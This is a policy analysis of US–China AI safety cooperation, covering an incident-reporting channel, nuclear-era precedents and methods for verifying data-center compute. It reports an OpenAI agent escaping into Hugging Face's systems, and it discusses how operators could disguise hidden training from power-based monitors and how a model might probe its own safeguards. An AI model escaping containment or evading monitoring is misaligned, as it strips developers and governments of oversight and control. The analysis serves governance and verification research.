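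Three days after the visit, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China was willing to keep talking with the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

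Trump and Xi met on November 19. Afterwards Bessent announced that they had agreed on human control of military AI. He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first version would be a drastic commitment, because it would cover guns already on some warships that can find and shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for an order. The second would not affect those guns, but it would go somewhat further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

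Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026). This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is a general aim for all AI rather than a rule for armed forces.

It is unclear whether Bessent and He, or their staffs, also held a separate session of the dialogue. A conversation between the presidents in Shenzhen might satisfy the American promise of an exchange "by November", but it fits less well with the Chinese plan to use the November session for specific problems that there had been no time to discuss in September. On November 24, five days after the leaders met, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. Trump and Xi expect to meet again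 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The incident channel

As Bessent described the channel, either government should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

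The fullest public description of the problem comes from the Chinese side. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on conversations with people close to the talks. It has the channel carrying news of models that escape or that their developers can no longer control, and lists what the governments must settle:

- which incidents to report, which depends on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
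- how soon after an incident the report is due
- what information to share
- what to do when a government fails to report

The list leaves out some awkward cases. Bessent complained in November about "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. If a criminal uses a model whose weights a Chinese company has published, the model has not escaped and may have worked as designed. Its developer may also have no record of the misuse, because the criminal can run the model on any suitable computer. The United States might call this an AI incident, while China might call it an ordinary crime.

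Two nuclear arrangements of the 1980s show how much detail a working channel needs. After the Chernobyl accident, governments negotiated a convention that requires a country to notify others when an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and affect their safety. It lists what the country must report, including the time, place and likely cause of the accident and the weather that will carry the material. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centers in Washington and Moscow, which exchange standard messages about events such as missile launches. Staff work there around the clock. Most of the messages they send are routine, which keeps the link in working order and helps staff recognize an unusual one.

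An AI channel would need a trigger that is equally easy to recognize. Radiation can be measured at a border, but an AI agent may cross borders routinely, simply by opening foreign websites. If governments had to report every agent that left its test environment, they would send many trivial alerts and reveal much about their companies' failures. Warnings sent only after serious damage would often come too late to help. One compromise would be to report any agent that enters a computer in the other country without permission, regardless of the damage it does. Companies could apply that rule quickly, but it would not cover a model that had escaped and was still running somewhere else.

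### The Hugging Face case

The channel's information would have to come from companies, as one incident shows. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

The two companies were in the best position to discover such an escape because their logs held the best evidence of it. Either could warn the other by telephone, and that warning mattered most for stopping the agent. The US government had no special means of monitoring either company's machines and could tell Beijing only what others had told it. A government channel would therefore have added very little in the first hours.

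It could have helped later if the agent had affected Chinese developers. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models through Hugging Face, and an agent with enough access might alter the model files before users download them. Even then, Hugging Face could warn its users faster than Bessent's staff could.

The channel would be much more useful if the agent had entered a Chinese company or ministry instead. Chinese investigators would find an intruder working from American computers and could not easily tell an accident from an attack. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments that distrust each other could easily mistake such incidents for deliberate escalation. A message from Washington might prevent retaliation if the Chinese believed it, but a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message. The United States would need to include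 details that Chinese investigators could check against their own logs, such as the addresses the agent used, when it connected and when engineers shut it down.

Those details would belong to OpenAI, so the US government would need the company's consent or a legal power to demand them. It would also need them within hours. California's 2025 law on frontier AI falls short of this. It gave large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state emergency office, or 24 hours if there was an imminent danger of death or serious injury. An escape that hurts nobody may not count as such an incident. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 require network operators to report serious security incidents to the authorities within hours. The Chinese government might therefore learn of an escape at a Chinese company sooner than the US government would learn of one at an American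 company, but it has no obligation to pass the news on.

A state AI program would shorten this chain because the government would own the logs. But the government would also have more to hide, and might hesitate to tell a rival that its best model had escaped, and especially to explain how it did.

### Who could supply the engineers

China sent diplomats to Geneva but seems to have since become more interested in technical talks. In October, its negotiators described to Yuyuan Tantian an agenda made up mostly of definitions, thresholds and reporting procedures, which diplomats cannot settle without engineers. A Tsinghua scholar has similarly called a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommended narrow technical exchanges. This is only indirect evidence of what Beijing prefers, since Yuyuan Tantian also wanted AI to be part of the broader relationship and wanted more countries to have a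 say.

The obvious American source of staff is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff test models, sometimes before release under voluntary agreements with companies, and could explain their methods without disclosing model weights. But the center is part of the Commerce Department, while the Treasury leads the talks. It also published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, so Chinese officials may see it more as a competitor's inspector than as a partner. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories have experience with both secrecy and foreign counterparts, though China's last exchange with them gives it reason to be wary.

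China has no single equivalent. In 2025 several state-backed institutes and universities, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in international work on AI safety. Its members can discuss how to test a model, and some train large models themselves, but none can speak for Alibaba or DeepSeek.

If the talks concern an actual incident, both governments would need engineers from the company involved, because an evaluator who tested a model in the spring may know nothing about what it did in the autumn. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. The companies would need to take part in that discussion too, since they would have to do the work and know best what is feasible. In 1988 one Soviet ministry could send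 the weapon designers to a meeting with their data and the authority to use it, but in 2026 neither government can do this without its companies.

### The unofficial channels

Experts outside government kept talking while the official channel was closed. The longest-running Track 2 dialogue on AI and security was started in 2019 by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Its first leaders were John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. They could not commit their governments but knew which officials to contact. The participants discussed military uses of AI and produced a glossary of AI terms in both languages. Agreed terms matter, since Yuyuan Tantian gives the lack of an agreed definition of "major risk" as a reason further cooperation would be impossible.

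The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in 2023, bring together scientists rather than former officials. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

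Some broader dialogues also cover AI. In October 2025, participants in a dialogue on the digital economy agreed that AI creates systemic risks that no country can handle alone, according to a consensus text published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025). The dialogue ended on the day Trump and Xi met in South Korea.

Government decisions are hard to trace to any of these meetings. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had discussed military AI for five years before the Lima statement, and the scientists had warned of self-copying systems two years before Chinese negotiators began asking how to report escapes. This order of events is consistent with the meetings having influenced officials, but officials had other sources for both ideas, and the alarm over Mythos seems to better explain the timing of the 2026 talks.

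The unofficial meetings have at least produced people on both sides who know the subject and one another, as the test measurements of 1988 did for the weapons laboratories. Unlike the weapons scientists, most of these people have no access to the systems under discussion. Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua center that runs the dialogue with Brookings, argued for cooperation in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), less than two weeks before the planned September session. Yuyuan Tantian interviewed a core participant in the Track 2 talks, along with a former OpenAI engineer and Jerry McNerney, a California state senator who suggested that California could cooperate with China before the federal government was ready.

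### The case against the talks

Some American officials would rather rely on staying ahead in AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A lead may well help against that threat, but it would not stop an American agent from escaping or a Chinese official from mistaking the escape for an attack. Bessent also runs the talks, so he evidently thinks the United States can negotiate with China while trying to stay ahead.

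China might also use the talks to win concessions elsewhere, above all on advanced chips. Holding the talks within the trade consultations makes such a bargain easier, and Brookings lists chip controls and Chinese access to American models among the issues the two sides still have to address. It is mildly reassuring that Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks in November even though the Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Beijing could still link the talks to chips later, for example by suspending them in response to the next restriction.

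China also has a poor record of answering in a crisis. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. Kelly and colleagues argue that, because of problems like this, the two countries should get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis, and routine messages would help them do so. Unlike a call between ministers, a written technical alert is useful even if nobody answers.

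The hardest objection to answer is that neither government can verify the other's promises. Inspectors from one country cannot tell whether a human will approve a missile launch by the other. The promises may still have some value if they lead officers to design their systems differently, but nobody outside the two armed forces would know.

Critics can also point out that, two months after the Washington summit, the incident channel still had no publicly known staff, threshold or procedure. That is accurate, but it may be too early to judge the channel. After Reagan and Gorbachev approved the joint test measurements in the 1980s, negotiators needed more than five months to finish the agreement, even though they already had the scientists, the instruments and a clear question.

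## What AI programs could safely work on together

The planned incident channel would carry warnings between the two governments, but it would not have their engineers work together on a technical problem. American and Russian weapons scientists began their joint work with magnetic fields, which both laboratories had already published on. Finding a similar subject for AI is harder, because research that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too.

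### Sorting subjects by risk

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four risks of doing safety research with a rival. The work could:

- make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways
- help the rival catch up
- expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's computer networks
- give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software

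They then apply these risks to four areas of research.

| Area | Why cooperation seems manageable | Main risks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI systems and their computers | Confirming a claim that both sides already know adds little to anyone's capabilities | Inspectors could learn about a data center's hardware and security; a rival could build in a way to fake compliance | Less challenging |
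| Protocols: shared standards, such as a definition of an AI incident | They mostly write down what both sides already know | Governments and companies could shape a standard to suit themselves | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software for safety research | Some software, such as a general program for running tests, reveals little | The same computers and software can speed up other AI work; a partner could tamper with them | More challenging |
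| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do | Tests measure a model without directly improving it | Methods for drawing out a model's best performance also improve it; some tests involve weapons secrets | More challenging |

These judgments are relative, and each area contains safer and riskier tasks. Two governments could compare tests for biased answers without revealing anything about weapons. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification systems in the open and paying outsiders to find weaknesses, to stop a partner from hiding a flaw. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors limited to an agreed resolution. Information barriers for warheads similarly limit what inspectors can learn.

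The ranking seems reasonable, but Bucknall and colleagues did not try to assess the benefits of cooperation. Protocols are safe partly because the engineers who write them need to show each other very little. A committee that defines an AI incident would help the new channel, but its members would gain little of the working experience that Ding considers necessary for sharing complex safety methods. Verification offers more of that experience because the partners have to build and test equipment.

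### When a safety technique also speeds up AI

RAND's 2025 commentary is more cautious. It recommends that the United States consider avoiding technical subjects with China and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead, because a safety technique may speed up development, and greater reliability may tempt a government to use a system in riskier settings, such as weapons. American officials similarly worried that Pakistan might keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks.

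Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good test of this argument. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the technique partly to make AI follow human intentions, but it also helped turn programs that continued a text into useful chatbots. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A rival that learned the technique from a safety exchange before it was published would have gained a great deal. But OpenAI published its results and Chinese developers now use the technique, so discussing it today would reveal almost nothing. RAND's argument is therefore much stronger for unpublished methods than for published ones.

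Tests of a model's ability to break into computers are less clearly safe to work on together. Such a test typically consists of practice targets and a program that checks whether the model got in. RAND points out that a developer can use the same targets and checker to train a model to attack. The two sides could still compare which skills they test, what score worries them and what they do when a model reaches it, without handing over the targets. The United States did something similar in 1962, when it described its coded locks without supplying any.

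Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth sharing, even with an adversary. This is sensible in principle, but the two governments could easily disagree about the numbers because there is no common scale for safety and capability. RAND also warns that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress becomes much faster. Chinese researchers might discover a withheld technique anyway, but the United States would still benefit from the delay.

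Sheehan calls the wider approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country reduces risks for its own reasons, and the two exchange some of what they learn without making their own efforts depend on the other's. China would have knowledge to share too, since it has several years' experience of registering and testing models under mandatory rules. RAND notes that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

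Brookings also suggests working on techniques for keeping a model inside a safe environment. Bucknall and colleagues think that testing such controls carries less risk than testing the models themselves. This work would also suit two governments worried about AI agents escaping, though engineers would have to leave out details of the defenses that an attacker could use. RAND's caution is a good reason to screen technical subjects one by one, as Younger did with Pavlovskii's list in 1992, but a weak reason to avoid them altogether.

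### A permissive action link for AI

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) mentions Ding's research as relevant to a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI". The phrase does not yet refer to a particular device. An AI equivalent of the nuclear lock would have to stop anyone from using a dangerous model without authorization, even someone who had stolen a copy.

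A lock of this kind would probably need several parts. The developer would encrypt the model's weights so that a stolen file was useless without the key. The chip running the model has to decrypt the weights, so it would need a protected area that outsiders could not read, and it would accept the key only when running approved software. At least two people would have to approve dangerous steps, such as copying the weights or removing the model's safeguards. The lock would also have to withstand the model itself, because an AI agent with access to the software, unlike a warhead, might look for flaws in the lock.

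Today's safeguards are closer to the early external locks on nuclear weapons. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Some AI chips already have a protected area for computation. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), these areas do not yet support jobs that run on several chips at once, and training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands of chips.

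Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology fits this proposal well. A government could announce that it requires two people to approve the release of a model's weights, and a rival could copy that rule without further help. A lock built into a chip is more like the locks inside modern warheads. To help a rival build one, engineers would have to discuss how an attacker might defeat it, and they could reveal how to attack their own country's chips.

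The fear of a hidden "kill switch" also applies, perhaps more strongly than in Pakistan, because Chinese developers have relied on American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Even if engineers overcame this distrust, the lock would not secure models whose weights are already public, and several of China's leading developers publish theirs.

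### Checking what a data center computes

Verification is a more promising subject for joint work, and the closest to what the weapons laboratories did in 1988. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two main tasks. Inspectors have to check that the declared work is what its operator says it is, and that nobody is doing undeclared work in known data centers or hidden ones.

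Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the network cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. They think each could eventually provide useful evidence on its own. But they say that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technical methods, and that nobody knows how well the human ones would work against a determined state. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also expect most methods to need years of research. They suggest that until then, inspectors who visit data centers and count chips could often make up for the missing technology.

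Researchers have since tested some of the sensors. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, a computer could distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and unrelated work with 97% accuracy. Training stands out mainly because power dips briefly each time the chip updates the model's weights. The probe does not record the weights or the data, although a detailed power record can reveal something about a model's design.

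An operator who wants to hide training can disguise this pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises. Their detector, trained on the other three, caught the hardest one only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to check for the dip raised the detection rate to at least 98%. Each disguise slowed training by an average of at least 28%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the permitted work and had the detector flag anything else, instead of teaching it what forbidden training looks like. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is a low rate for one chip, but 10,000 chips with the same rate would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on an honest reference recording. If the operator slips some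 training into the recording, the detector can miss later violations without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can check the detector by running training they know about, but this does not expose every kind of corruption in the recording.

Neither experiment measured how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, address that question with a simple energy balance:

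E = r · C + E₀

The total energy used is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation, plus the energy that goes to cooling, idling and other overhead. An inspector can measure the total from outside the chip but does not know the energy per operation. On an Nvidia A100, that figure ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because less precise arithmetic takes less energy. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy per operation and use the energy saved for something else.

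Even if inspectors know which kind of arithmetic the declared work uses, they cannot use a power record alone to rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use faster, less precise arithmetic. It falls to 0.059 if inspectors can also re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepts further restrictions. Power meters are therefore useful for checking other evidence but weak evidence by themselves.

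*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network tap that records a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data center. The fingerprint, called a hash, is a short number computed from the data. Anyone with the original data can recompute the hash, but nobody can recover the data from it.

The inspectors receive only the fingerprints. Later they pick some at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work and checks the result. If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding a misreported one. Glass splitters on the cable let the operator confirm that only fingerprints reach the inspectors. This avoids the problem of having to trust a processor that the other side built, which engineers never fully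 solved for information barriers.

The device would make it harder to send the results of a hidden training run out over the network, but it would not prevent the run itself. The secure facility would still have to reproduce AI calculations that can come out slightly differently each time, guards would have to stop anyone from bringing in a transmitter, and intelligence agencies would have to look for secret data centers. Chips might eventually do more of the checking themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof processor beside each chip that attaches a signed "receipt" to every intermediate result, so that an inspector could add up the operations behind a finished model.

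Few Chinese researchers appear to work on treaty verification. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people discussed what to build first at a workshop in Berkeley, California, and concluded that a community working on treaty verification was "essentially nonexistent" in mainland China. They were judging from California, so they may have missed government work. Some Chinese scientists do support the idea. At a Track 2 meeting in Venice, Western and Chinese academics recommended verification as one of the subjects for cooperation.

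The absence of Chinese engineers is a practical problem because Beijing would have good reason to distrust a monitoring device designed entirely by Americans. Earlier joint testing would help. Sandia National Laboratories, whose Cooperative Monitoring Center works on such problems, has published a recommendation that American national laboratories help run future dialogues. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* names the 1988 experiment as an inspiration. Amodo, an engineering firm, builds verification equipment and so has a commercial interest, but it is already working on a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running declared work.

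### An illustration: an AI counterpart to the 1988 tests

In a hypothetical experiment, each country would declare a training job in advance and run it in one of its own data centers. Engineers from both countries would measure both jobs. The jobs would use a published model design and public data, so the training itself would contain no secrets. On some days the host would secretly add other work, and the visitors would try to detect it.

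Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the job runs for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their maximum speed. The total is

C = 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about two and a half times the figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, given in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

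Visitors could count the chips and time the job, but they would not know that usage was 40%. If they knew only that it was between 30% and 50%, their estimate would run from 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. This is an uncertainty factor of roughly 1.3, similar to the one the State Department claimed for CORRTEX at a Soviet test site.

A power meter would provide a second estimate. Suppose its reading, minus overhead, shows that the chips used 1.65 × 10¹³ joules, and that energy per operation varies as much as it did for 16-bit arithmetic on the A100. Re-running a sample of the job on an identical chip might then establish the energy per operation to within 5%.

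| Evidence | Assumption | Estimate, in units of 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count and running time | Chips run at 30% to 50% of maximum speed | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Power meter alone | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation | 0.75 to 1.5 |
| Power meter and a re-run sample | 1.6 picojoules per operation, give or take 5% | 0.98 to 1.09 |

The declared job itself gives another estimate. Training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token, or fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore need

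6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Chips often repeat some calculations to save memory, which can raise the number of operations they perform by about a third. The two sides would have to agree beforehand whether to count the repeated operations, much as negotiators in 1988 had to agree which reading counted as the true yield.

Independent estimates narrow the range in the same way as different seismic waves did. Three methods with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 each would have a combined factor of

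exp(ln 1.3 / √3) ≈ 1.16

The estimate would then range from about 0.9 to 1.2 × 10²⁵. But this formula applies to random errors, and a host who cheats can push several measurements in the same direction.

The results of Kimpson and colleagues give a rough idea of how much computation a cheating host could hide. At full speed, the data center could perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the month. If the A100 results applied to it, a power meter alone might leave room for about 3 × 10²⁵ hidden operations, more than the declared job. The best case, a fraction of 0.059, would still leave room for about 1.5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so even in the best case, power meters and re-running alone would be too imprecise to enforce their limit at this data center. These methods could support a much higher limit, or inspectors could add network taps.

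### Where the comparison with 1988 fails

The treaty limited yield, which is a single physical quantity. The amount of computation used to train a model is an imperfect guide to what it can do, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with fewer operations. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years. Models can also solve harder problems by working on them for longer, without new training. NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, goes further and calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and limit.

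Daley (2026) answers in *Proving the Negative* that a count of operations can still give warning. A very large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and it leaves evidence before the model is ready. Governments would have to revise the threshold as methods improved. Yield was also an imperfect measure of military danger, since it left out the accuracy and number of a country's missiles. The 150-kiloton limit itself came from political bargaining. But the physics that linked a crushed cable to a yield did not change, so the comparison still favors the nuclear case.

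A more serious difference is that a trained model can be copied, whereas a test explosion happens once, in one place. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A person can also remember the methods used to make it and take them elsewhere. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run after it has finished, destroying the computers will not undo it. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity. Network taps would help prevent copying over a cable, but only searches and guards could stop someone from carrying out a drive.

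The speed of change in AI also limits what governments can borrow from the past. An international group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing methods for monitoring a complete ban on nuclear tests. An AI monitoring system that took that long to develop would be useless by the time it was ready. Daley proposes short rounds of testing that the partners can revise, starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Equipment outside the chip should become outdated more slowly than equipment built into it, though inspectors would still need new reference recordings whenever chips or training methods changed.

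Monitoring can also reveal more than either side intends. A long record of power use may show when a laboratory runs its experiments and how reliable its computers are, whereas engineers in 1988 had to protect only a few milliseconds of data from each test. Daley notes that better AI would let a rival extract more from the same data, including data stored years earlier. A government that fears this will allow less monitoring, and its rival, left more uncertain, will demand more. Daley wants inspectors to be able to show what they collected and kept, and accepts that some leakage is unavoidable.

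Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which policies are unlikely to work for AI. On that reading, the most useful practice to copy from the US–Soviet work of 1988 is testing instruments together before an agreement's terms are final. A single numerical limit fixed for decades would not suit AI.

### A joint laboratory

The most ambitious proposal is for the United States and China to build frontier AI together. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that a race for military dominance could lead the trailing country to attack before it loses. They consider disarmament unrealistic because both countries would lose the civilian benefits of AI. But a model costs almost nothing to copy, so the leading country could close the gap at once by sharing its model.

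A promise to share models would not be credible, since either country could keep its best model secret and hand over an inferior one. To solve this, Goldstein and Salib propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world. It would combine a leading developer from each country (they suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek, under the name "OpenSeek"), and both governments would direct their AI investment to it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. Each country would also get roughly half the computing power for running models, because a country with far fewer chips could run far fewer copies.

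The plan makes good use of the property of AI that most complicates verification, but it does not remove the problem of trust. Either government could still run a better project in secret, and the other would want to search for it. To do so, it would have to find undeclared computing power, which is one of the hardest tasks in verification. The agreement to divide computing power would also require the United States to abandon much of its chip export policy. Companies outside the project would have to join it or fall behind.

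The laboratory looks like a poor place to start, judged by the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues identify. Its purpose is to advance AI and help whichever country is behind. Its staff would share the most valuable training methods, and each government would have to worry about backdoors in the other's contributions. Goldstein and Salib see the spread of knowledge as an advantage, a view that makes sense only if both governments have given up trying to win. American and Russian weapons scientists never designed a warhead together, even when relations were at their best.

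Joint scientific projects can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, an international fusion project whose members include the United States, China and Russia, is nine years behind schedule. They discuss a smaller alternative, a shared computing cluster for safety research that could also be used to test verification methods. The cluster could still be misused or tampered with, but the two governments could try it without first agreeing to end their competition.

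## State programs and private firms compared

A joint laboratory, a shared test or even an incident report requires people on both sides who have the authority to take part. Governments gave them that authority in all five of the main nuclear cases, but the results were very different.

| | Test measurements, 1988 | Joint physics and material security, 1992–2014 | Nunn–Lugar in Russia, 1991–2013 | Warhead safety exchange, 1995–2005 | American–Chinese exchange, 1994–1999 |
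|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Soviet negotiators | Scientists at Sarov and Los Alamos | Two US senators | Sarov proposed it; Sandia began the work | Scientists who had exchanged visits since 1978 |
| Who authorized it | Reagan and Gorbachev | The US Energy Department and the Russian atomic energy ministry | Congress, then an agreement with Russia | Both governments, by formal agreement | A US interagency group and the Chinese weapons academy |
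| Balance between the sides | Equal | Equal in science; the United States paid | Donor and recipient | Equal on paper; the United States paid for much of it | Each paid its own costs |
| What they exchanged | Site access, and the yields of past tests | Experiments, data, sensors and accounting methods | Equipment and services for destroying weapons | Unclassified safety methods | Workshops and a model storage room |
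| How they protected secrets | Equipment that ignored sensitive signals | Screened topics and limited visits | Russia took its own warheads apart | A special category for sensitive information | Four approved subjects, escorts and background checks |
| What ended it | They finished the job | The break over Crimea | Russia let the agreement expire | The agreement lapsed | The Cox Report and the Chinese withdrawal |

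The 1988 measurements, the laboratory work that began in 1992 and the warhead safety exchange came closest to achieving their participants' goals. In each, engineers on both sides had knowledge the other side needed, and senior officials in both governments supported the work. The partners also started with something small or well defined and, before visitors arrived, agreed on what would stay secret.

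The American–Chinese exchange also had elaborate security rules, but the US government had excluded most of the subjects that interested the Chinese weapons designers. Nunn–Lugar destroyed many weapons, but on terms that Russia resented. None of the five programs appears to have ended because of a proven leak.

All five were arrangements between state institutions, so they cannot show that private firms would have done worse. The private contacts that took place alongside them are a fairer test. The environmental group that put seismometers in Kazakhstan arrived two years before the government teams, the disk-drive maker Seagate was talking to a Russian weapons institute in 1989, and Stanford's workshops with Chinese weapons scientists continued after the laboratories' own contacts had collapsed. Private groups were often quicker, and some lasted longer, but none could exchange secret data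 or bring a foreign engineer close to a weapon.

Nobody appears to have published a full argument that state AI programs would find contact with rivals easier than firms do. Several writers support or dispute individual steps of such an argument, so it makes sense to test the conditions separately.

### Who can speak, and what they can disclose

One official with enough authority can open a channel quickly, as Energy Secretary Watkins did in 1991. But Sarov's earlier offers had gone unanswered, which suggests that having a single counterpart helps only if that person wants to act.

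The US and Chinese governments have already found counterparts for talks on AI without owning the leading developers. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) describes their dialogue as formal and bilateral. The planned incident channel still had no publicly known staff in mid-November, and a state program could supply people with firsthand knowledge of the systems. In providing counterparts, state ownership would therefore add technical knowledge more than authority.

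A company can appoint a counterpart just as easily, but that person can speak only for the company. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said in September 2026 that the company had been in contact with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Even if those three agreed on what to tell a Chinese developer, they could not commit Meta or SpaceX to it.

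Governments have a clearer advantage over companies in deciding what to disclose, but they made little use of it in the nuclear cases. Apart from exchanging the yields of past tests in 1988, they shared mostly unclassified or published work. A company could share its own material on similar terms.

The power to disclose also depends on what the government owns. Under standard federal contract terms, a contractor can limit the government's right to share technical data that the contractor developed at its own expense. If Washington hired OpenAI to build a national model with methods that OpenAI already had, the government might own the model and still need the company's consent to explain to a Chinese engineer how it worked. Los Alamos had less of this problem because the government had paid for its weapons work from the beginning.

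### Trade secrets, investors and competition law

American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that explained an unpublished method to a Chinese competitor could lose that protection unless the competitor first promised confidentiality. The company would then have to trust the promise or try to enforce it in another country's courts. A state program would not depend on the method for income, although it might have military reasons to keep it secret.

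Investors are only a limited obstacle to safety exchanges by private firms. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts rarely overrule directors who act in good faith and inform themselves properly. OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Directors could defend a modest safety exchange as a way to avoid an accident that would hurt the whole industry, though they would have much more trouble defending giving away a valuable training method.

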